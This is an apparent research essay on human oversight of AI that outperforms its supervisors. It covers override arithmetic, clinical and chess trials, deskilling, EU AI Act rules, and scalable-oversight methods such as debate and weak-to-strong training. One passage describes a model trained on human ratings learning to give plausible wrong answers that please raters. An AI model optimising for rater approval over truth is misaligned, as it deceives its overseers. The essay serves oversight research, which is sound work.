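| 90% | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 1 in 2 |
| 99% | 1,080 | 90 | 990 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 1,008 | 9 | 999 | 1 in 112 |

Raising the system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of its errors but hardly any of its disagreements with the expert, because nearly all disagreements come from the expert's mistakes. The remaining errors also take more work to find. An expert who reviews all 10,000 cases reads 111 cases for each error she could correct at 99% accuracy, and 1,111 at 99.9%.

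If an expert who is right 90% of the time overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it, the final answers are all her own and are 90% accurate, however good the system is. If the system is right 99% of the time, her overrides raise the number of errors in 10,000 cases from 100 to 1,000. Her review helps only if she can tell which disagreements are worth acting on.

### Overriding selectively

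Suppose the expert overrides only when she feels sure, which happens in 60% of the disagreements in which she is right and 2% of those in which she is wrong. With the 99% system, she corrects 54 errors and introduces about 20, so accuracy rises to about 99.3%. With the 99.9% system, she corrects about 5 errors and still introduces 20, which more than doubles the total number of errors. Her judgement is the same in both cases, and she is 30 times as likely to override when she is right as when she is wrong. To break even, she has to be 11 times as likely with the first system and 111 times as likely with the second.

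The values of *h* and *a* should be those for the kind of case at hand rather than overall averages. A system that is right 99% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time on X-rays of patients with metal implants. If the expert is still right on 90% of those X-rays, the system is wrong in 69% of their disagreements about them, and she should usually override it. She may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a scan belongs to a different patient. So it can make sense to have experts review the kinds of cases a system is known to handle poorly, even long after it has surpassed them on average.

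The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly overriding a "no cancer" reading leads to one unnecessary scan, while wrongly accepting it lets a tumour grow, a 1 in 12 chance that the system is wrong may be enough reason to order the scan.

Shared errors make overrides less useful. Suppose the 99% system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the expert makes the same error in 50 of them. Those 50 cause no disagreement, so anyone who reviews only disagreements will miss them. The expert is right about the other 50 but wrong in 950 cases where the system is right, so the system is wrong in only 1 in 20 disagreements. An expert who shared none of the system's errors would do only a little better. She would be right about all 100 but still wrong in 1,000 other cases, so the system would be wrong in 1 in 11 disagreements.

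The formula also assumes that the expert decides before she sees the system's answer. In practice, people often see it first and accept it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55% even when the information they needed was available to check.

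### What trials of human–AI teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone, and both together. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. The teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

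One of the experiments tested different tasks with the same design and the same AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If the errors were independent, these figures imply that people chose the right side in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, while always siding with the AI would have been right in more than two-thirds. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. That is close to the most they could reach by choosing between the two answers, since at least one would be right about 95% of the time if the errors were independent.

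Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems plausible and fits the arithmetic, since a weaker reviewer has more mistaken objections to sort through. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well the teams did.

Results varied enormously between experiments, though, and a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. The overall finding is strong evidence against giving a weaker human the final decision on everything, but it is little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

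Doctors using a language model have shown a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so doctors gained little from access to a system that diagnosed these cases better than they did. However, the case summaries already contained the relevant facts, which a doctor with a real patient has to find out first.

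In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of more than 100,000 women in which an AI first scored one group's scans for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read each of the others, with the AI's marks to help. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under normal screening, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. No group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists' overrides helped. It does show that hospitals can use an AI to decide which scans need more human attention, and that this can work much better than giving every scan the same amount.

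The evidence is more mixed for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to steer the camera, so a hospital can't leave the job to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At Zhou's own hospital, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and her unit stopped using the AI.

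Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found that the benefit of AI depended on the doctor's experience. Among seven less experienced Norwegian doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% without AI to 39.5% with it. Among six experienced doctors, the share did not change significantly (28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it). The experienced doctors may have ignored good advice or had little to gain from it, but the trial can't show which.

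### How chess teams lost their advantage

Chess is the best-known example of a person and a computer together once performing better than either alone. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them the two drew 3–3. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later attributed their win to the way they worked with their machines rather than their skill at chess.

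The people on such teams compared the recommendations of different engines and chose which lines deserved a longer search. They also rejected moves in positions that engines misjudged, such as blocked ones where an extra piece is worth nothing. As engines improved, they misjudged fewer positions, and programmers automated much of the team members' other work. People still disagreed with the engines, but they were right less often. A grandmaster who objects to thirteen moves and is right about one, as in the earlier example, is in nearly the same situation as the expert facing the 99% system.

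Frequent draws further reduced the value of human input. In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw. Players who act on their own ideas risk losing a game they would have drawn, and even a good idea rarely produces a win against an opponent who also has an engine.

Arbital's date of about 2016 for the end of the teams' advantage is a rough guide at best. The date probably depends on the time limit, since a person can add more in a game that lasts months than in one that lasts minutes.

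### The cost of attention

A reviewer's effort also affects how many errors she catches, and a reliable AI gives her little reason to look hard. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies an employer who can't observe a reviewer's effort and pays her according to the accuracy of the final answers. It proves that the cost of keeping her attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

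Suppose careful checking takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 per case and catches 90% of the system's errors, while careless checking catches none. Her employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, careful checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.9*p*, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least 1/(0.9*p*) dollars. That is about $11 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, $111 at 1%, and $1,111 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay the bonus on nearly every case, because nearly all of the system's answers were already right.

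A different payment rule avoids this. The employer could plant some errors, much as airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images their security staff inspect, and pay the reviewer for each one she catches. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a reward of $56 per catch makes careful checking worthwhile and costs about a dollar per case, no matter how reliable the system becomes. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, which becomes much harder to achieve once the system no longer makes clumsy mistakes and experts have trouble recognising those that remain.

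The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied a version of the same problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion that an employer may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, or else give up on review and accept occasional failures. They also think it helps if a system's failures are predictable, and a simple example supports this. Suppose one system makes 100 errors scattered over 10,000 cases, and another makes 250, all among 500 cases of a recognisable type. An expert who is right 90% of the time could read only those 500 and leave 50 errors in total. The selective expert described above would have to read all 10,000 of the first system's cases and leave about 66.

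Who makes the final decision can also affect how much effort people put in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into gathering information if they know that an AI will usually decide. An organisation may then do better by leaving the decision to a person, even though the AI predicts more accurately. This is the best theoretical case for keeping human authority over a superior system, but it requires people to find out things the system doesn't know, so it doesn't justify having a radiologist look again at the same image.

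Supervisors may also never find out that a system is better than they are. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a result by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which this happens because people check only some decisions. For instance, a radiologist who dismisses a flagged scan orders no biopsy, so she may not learn for years that the flag was right. If she follows up only the flags she agrees with, her records will include her successes but few of her mistakes.

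### Whether people lose their skill

All of this assumes the expert's accuracy is fixed, but it may fall if she stops practising. If *h* drops from 90% to 85%, a 99% system is wrong in about 1 in 18 disagreements with her instead of 1 in 12. In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, the doctors had the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma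 or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period.

A drop of six percentage points within three months would be serious, but there are reasons for caution. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, and adjustment may not account for every difference between the groups. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill in this way.

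The Norwegian trial addressed the same worry with a different design. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, for an estimated odds ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate of 0.69, but a smaller fall is compatible with both studies, since the Polish interval ran up to 0.89. After adjustment, the less experienced doctors also showed no lasting change, though some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

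The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using the tool. One possible cause is that doctors' eyes move less when software marks the screen for them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might miss more on a day without them, then recover the habit of searching within weeks. Neither study followed doctors for the many years over which people fear skill will decay.

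Even if the Polish figures are right, they don't show that AI made patients worse off overall. In the 44 trials, AI raised detection by 8 percentage points in the examinations that used it. If it lowers detection by 6 points in examinations without it, a hospital still detects more overall as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the apparent benefit in such trials came from doctors doing worse without AI, in which case the break-even point would be higher. The loss would matter most to a hospital that relied on its doctors to take over when the system failed or to notice when it was wrong.

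How much practice people need to keep their skill depends on what they learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people lose skill on cases they leave to the AI and gain it only when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong. If a case of the second kind restores *r* times as much skill as a case of the first kind removes, and the AI fails on a share *p* of cases, people have to work on at least this share of all cases themselves:

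1 / (1 + *rp*)

With *r* = 10, the share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases, 91% when it fails on 1%, and 99% when it fails on 0.1%. A radiology department with an excellent AI would have to read nearly every scan by hand to stay in practice, and so would lose much of the AI's benefit.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* also considers people who learn from those cases at a reduced rate, and correctly notes that the required share still rises as the AI improves. But the rise can be tiny. If a case the AI gets right teaches half as much as an AI failure and *r* is again 10, the share goes from 15% to 17% as the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer, and then compares the two, probably learns something even when the AI is right.

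The problem may be worse for people who have never had the skill. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) worry that AI will remove the junior jobs in which people develop the judgement they later need to supervise it. Colonoscopy offers a little evidence against this. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but the study included only six. The trainees still did the examinations themselves, unlike a junior lawyer whose firm no longer gives her contracts to draft.

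### Learning from a stronger system

A system that is better than people can also teach them, which would raise *h* instead of lowering it. Go is a good place to look for this because players have had free access to superhuman programs since 2017. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move with a strong program:

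decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the move the program rates highest gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. Players' scores rose after superhuman programs appeared, and their games became more novel, meaning that they reached a move not in the database earlier. More novel moves also tended to be better. The researchers concluded that AI had led players to break with tradition and make better decisions.

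In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale disputes this. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and a game played to the end lasts about 240. An earlier paper by a related group found no improvement after move 60, when the critic thinks most games are decided. Before move 60, strong players rely heavily on memorised sequences, so the scores may have risen because players now memorise the program's sequences instead of the old ones.

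Shin and colleagues had tested for this. They argued that if players were only repeating memorised moves, the improvement should vanish once a game reached a new board position, but it did not. The critic replies that Go players memorise patterns in one corner of the board rather than whole positions. In one of the critic's own games, the whole position was new from move 7, yet both players were still following memorised sequences at move 36. So the test can't separate memory from understanding as it might in chess, where the whole position matters to nearly every move.

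The critic seems to be right about the test, but the conclusion that AI has had little effect on human play is less secure. Memorising better openings still improves a player's Go, even if it isn't the understanding one would hope for. Memorisation would be of little use to a supervisor, however, because someone who has memorised a system's answers will repeat its mistakes and so never object to them.

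Lantz, in *go lives*, describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, took a two-stone handicap against the program KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. Ke Jie had lost with the same handicap in 2018. Shin's better result could mean that the best players have learned from programs, but four games between different players and different programs can't establish it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people new chess ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that appeared in its games but not in human ones. They kept the patterns that helped another AI choose AlphaZero's moves, reasoning that people might also be able to learn what one AI could teach another. Then they picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

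Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of chess positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions before trying new ones based on the same patterns. Between the first and last sets, their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. In one early position, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero had put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move, which weakened the black king enough to make a queen sacrifice work later. The grandmaster solved none of the first four positions based on that pattern and two of the last four.

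The sample was small. Each of the four grandmasters tried 12 or 16 positions per round, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set may have been easier. On at least one pattern, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move at first but missed it in a later position. Still, these were some of the best players in the world, with ratings above 2600, and after seeing a few examples they seem to have learned ideas that were new to them despite a lifetime of chess.

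Learning of this kind is unlikely to close the gap with a much better system. If an expert halved her errors, so that she was right 95% of the time, a system that is right 99% of the time would still be wrong in only about 1 in 6 of their disagreements. Learning would help more if it taught her to recognise which of her objections are good. In the first round of the experiment, for example, one grandmaster chose a pawn advance but, after seeing AlphaZero's quiet queen move, could explain what that move prevented.

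### What the law asks of a human overseer

Some laws require human oversight whatever its effect on accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

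These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's original text put medical devices in the second group.

Article 14 makes an override possible, but the World Economic Forum article objects that a legal chance to intervene doesn't guarantee that the overseer can still tell when to do so. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots have to do, and requiring evidence that overseers could really override it. That evidence needs to show whether their overrides are correct as well as whether they dare to disagree. On the earlier assumptions, an overseer who reversed 12 decisions by a system that is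 99% accurate would look independent but would be wrong about 11 of them.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each independently catches 90% of false matches, they will both confirm only 1 in 100. But if each also recognises 90% of true matches, they will both confirm only 81%. Requiring both to agree may well reduce overall accuracy, but it is still reasonable if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing a suspect.

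Malpractice law could push doctors in the opposite direction. Doctors must provide the care that a reasonable practitioner would, and Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that this standard will come to require using machines once they are demonstrably better at diagnosis. A doctor who wrongly overrules the machine will then find it very hard to defend herself in court, while one who follows it will be fairly safe. Doctors and machines might do better together at first, because they make different mistakes, but as the machines improve, the pressure to leave diagnosis to them will become overwhelming.

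Froomkin and his co-authors think medicine could eventually get worse if machines made most diagnoses. Future systems learn from medical records, so they would partly be learning from earlier systems, and fewer doctors would be able to notice a systematic mistake. Froomkin and his co-authors therefore propose changing the standard of care to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

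The prediction depends on how courts treat new technology. They usually judge doctors by what the profession customarily does, so a better machine may not become the legal standard until most doctors use it. Until then, a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation from the machine and harms a patient may face more legal risk than one who ignores it. The concern about records also seems weaker for diseases that later tests reveal, since a biopsy result doesn't depend on who made the first diagnosis.

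The proposed remedy could also harm patients. If "meaningful" participation means that a doctor can replace the machine's diagnosis with her own, and the machine is much better than she is, most of her changes will be mistakes. A hospital could avoid some of this harm by having doctors diagnose a random sample of cases before they see the machine's answer, and treating any disagreement as a reason for further tests rather than an automatic override. That would keep doctors in practice and produce some records that are independent of the machine. Whether 5% or 50% of cases would be enough depends on how much doctors learn from cases that the machine gets right, which nobody has measured well.

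## Training and judging a system stronger than its supervisor

Developers train many systems on experts' judgements, so those judgements matter both before and after a system is in use. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

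Training on human ratings works well up to about expert level, since good raters can tell most of the system's bad answers from its good ones. It can take a system somewhat past its raters, because people often recognise a better answer than they could have written. It goes wrong when raters can't recognise the better answer. Suppose a model could answer 1,000 questions correctly, but on 100 of them the raters prefer a plausible wrong answer. If the model learns to predict the raters well enough, it will give the wrong answer to those 100, so it will be right only 90% of the time even though its answers always please the raters. A weaker model that knew only 600 of the answers could still learn a lot from the same raters.

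There is good evidence that people reward what looks right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI-written arguments about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and padding moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the reward instead of a person. For other fields, researchers are working on scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let weaker supervisors judge or train stronger systems.

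### Stand-ins for a superhuman system

To check whether a method of supervision worked, researchers need to know the right answers, but when a system is better than every human, nobody may know them. So researchers test methods on tasks where the supervisor is weaker than the system but someone else knows the answers.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable answers to medical questions from a model that knows more medicine than they do. They could question it, ask it to criticise itself or compare several of its answers, but they couldn't ask a doctor. Doctors would then score the final answers. If these were about as good as the doctors' own, the method would have worked.

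An advantage of sandwiching is that the supervisors are people, as they would be with a superhuman system. But experiments with people are slow and expensive, and the design works only while the experts are better than the model. Once the model passes them, their scores have the same problems as any reference answers from weaker judges.

### A small model supervising a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with models. They trained a small model on the right answers to a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the right answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

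(result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the gap recovered is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, or 50%. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the right answers. In this example, the large model gets 25% of the questions wrong, compared with 10% at the ceiling.

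A large model can outperform the small model whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Suppose the small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and mislabels a fifth of them at random. The simplest rule that fits the labels is still "positive or negative", and the large model can apply that rule better than the small one. But if the small model always takes sarcasm literally, the large model can learn to do that too.

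The largest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers, even against the labels, raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
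| Predicting human preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last row is discouraging because predicting preferences is what a reward model does. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess, so the results give no general rule for what happens as the gap widens.

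Burns and colleagues found that the students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the errors. When the gap was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they fitted the labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

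Later theory is consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must already be good, and that training the student too long on the supervisor's labels harms its performance.

### Debate

Burns and colleagues took the supervisor's labels as given and tried to get more out of them. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to improve the supervisor's judgements instead. A typical version goes as follows:

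1. A researcher assigns two copies of a model different answers to the same question.
2. Each copy writes an argument for its answer.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, usually for a few rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winning side gets the reward.

Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 500-page contract lets a tenant leave early. One quotes a clause that seems to allow it, and the other quotes a later clause that cancels the first. The judge then has to read only those two clauses instead of the whole contract.

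Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. People are bad at resisting a single adviser on subjects they know little about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments persuaded people with low confidence equally well whether the claims were true or false. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth and so had the least need of an adviser.

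The best-known early success with debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the judges lacked the text rather than the ability to understand it. A superhuman system's supervisor might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

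Newer studies have tried to test judges who are less capable, not just less informed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. They chose the 507 participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

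The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below 50% and would have improved just by guessing the second time. A fairer comparison is between the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so this difference could easily be chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among people who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, though they gave only about 28% of the verdicts.

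AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Accuracy also fell for all three small open models when they judged without planted beliefs. This matters because training a large model takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them.

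Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps. In their version of debate, one model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

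In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that a better critic would help a judge that checks its objections. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list, the judge can check that one case even if it couldn't write the program.

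If the explanation is right, a wider capability gap should help debate because the critic knows more that the judge doesn't, but it also makes the critic's objections harder for the judge to check. Rhetoric matters more when the judge can't check them. Liu and colleagues also used debates in their detective-story experiment, so their participants fell for padding and jargon even though an opponent was there to object.

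### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful supervision depends on the gap in ability between a supervisor and a stronger system. They treated supervision as a game between the two and gave each player an Elo rating for its skill at that game. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, estimated from public votes between chatbots' answers.

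They propose that skill at a task is flat, then rises, then is flat again as general ability increases. Below some level *g*₁, a model can't do the task at all, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above some higher level *g*₂, it already plays as well as the task allows. In between, the rating for the task is

*E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

where *g* is general ability, *E*₁ is the rating on the lower flat part, and *α* is the number of task points gained for each point of general ability.

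Suppose, for example, that *g*₁ is 1,000, *g*₂ is 1,400, *α* is 0.5, and the same curve applies to both players. A supervisor with a general rating of 1,000 is 100 task points behind a system rated 1,200 and wins 36% of the time. It is 200 task points behind a system rated 1,400 and wins 24% of the time. It also wins 24% of the time against a system rated 1,800, because general ability above 1,400 doesn't improve the system's performance at this task. Supervision therefore gets harder only as long as greater general ability makes the system better at evading it.

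In practice, general ability affects the supervisor's and the system's ratings differently. In debate, the judges' ratings rose with general ability on the main set of questions, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. This is encouraging because it suggests that a stronger debater isn't much harder to judge.

The overall estimate is much less encouraging. For a gap of 400 general points, Engels and colleagues put the chance of success in debate at 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. They calculated this from the fitted curves, not from an experiment with that gap, and assumed that neither curve has reached its upper flat part. The estimate also allows for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and it uses the number of steps that gives the best result. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every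 check has to succeed. If ten independent checks each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too hard for any one expert because they cross several fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

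Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, they have the right answer. If she says no, they know one wrong answer. Let *q* be the share of these "no" questions on which the system avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. Its accuracy is then estimated by

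(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and a specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong answers at random, a system that answers incorrectly picks the ruled-out answer about a third of the time. A system that avoids the ruled-out answer on 90% of questions picks it on 10%, so it must be wrong on about 30%. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Partial judgements carry less information than right answers, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many for an equally precise estimate of accuracy, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. On a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, estimated accuracy was 10.8% from ruled-out answers and 19.4% from right answers, and the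 first estimate varied widely between runs. On medical abstracts the two estimates were much closer, at 68.8% and 70.4%. Yin and colleagues also used partial judgements to choose between automatically designed AI systems, and the systems they chose did better than hand-designed ones.

These tests used no real specialists. The researchers derived perfect specialists' judgments from the known right answers. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. Suppose a system answers 1,000 four-option questions perfectly, and specialists wrongly reject the right answer 10% of the time when it is in their field. About 250 questions go to specialists whose field contains the right answer, and they wrongly reject it on 25. On the other 750, the specialists correctly reject a wrong answer. The system avoids the rejected answer on 750 of the 775 questions with a rejection, so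 its estimated accuracy is about 90% instead of 100%.

The method therefore extends human supervision to questions too broad for one person, but it doesn't help much when a question is too hard for the relevant specialist. It also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. If a patient has a disease that nobody has described, every specialist will correctly say no, but the formula will still treat one of the listed answers as right.

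### AI that assists the rater

Another approach is to give human raters an AI assistant, but they may then repeat the AI's mistakes, which are the ones they most need to correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The 416 raters worked in groups of three, and each group's most common answer was used.

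Without assistance, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, and the Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. But they often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

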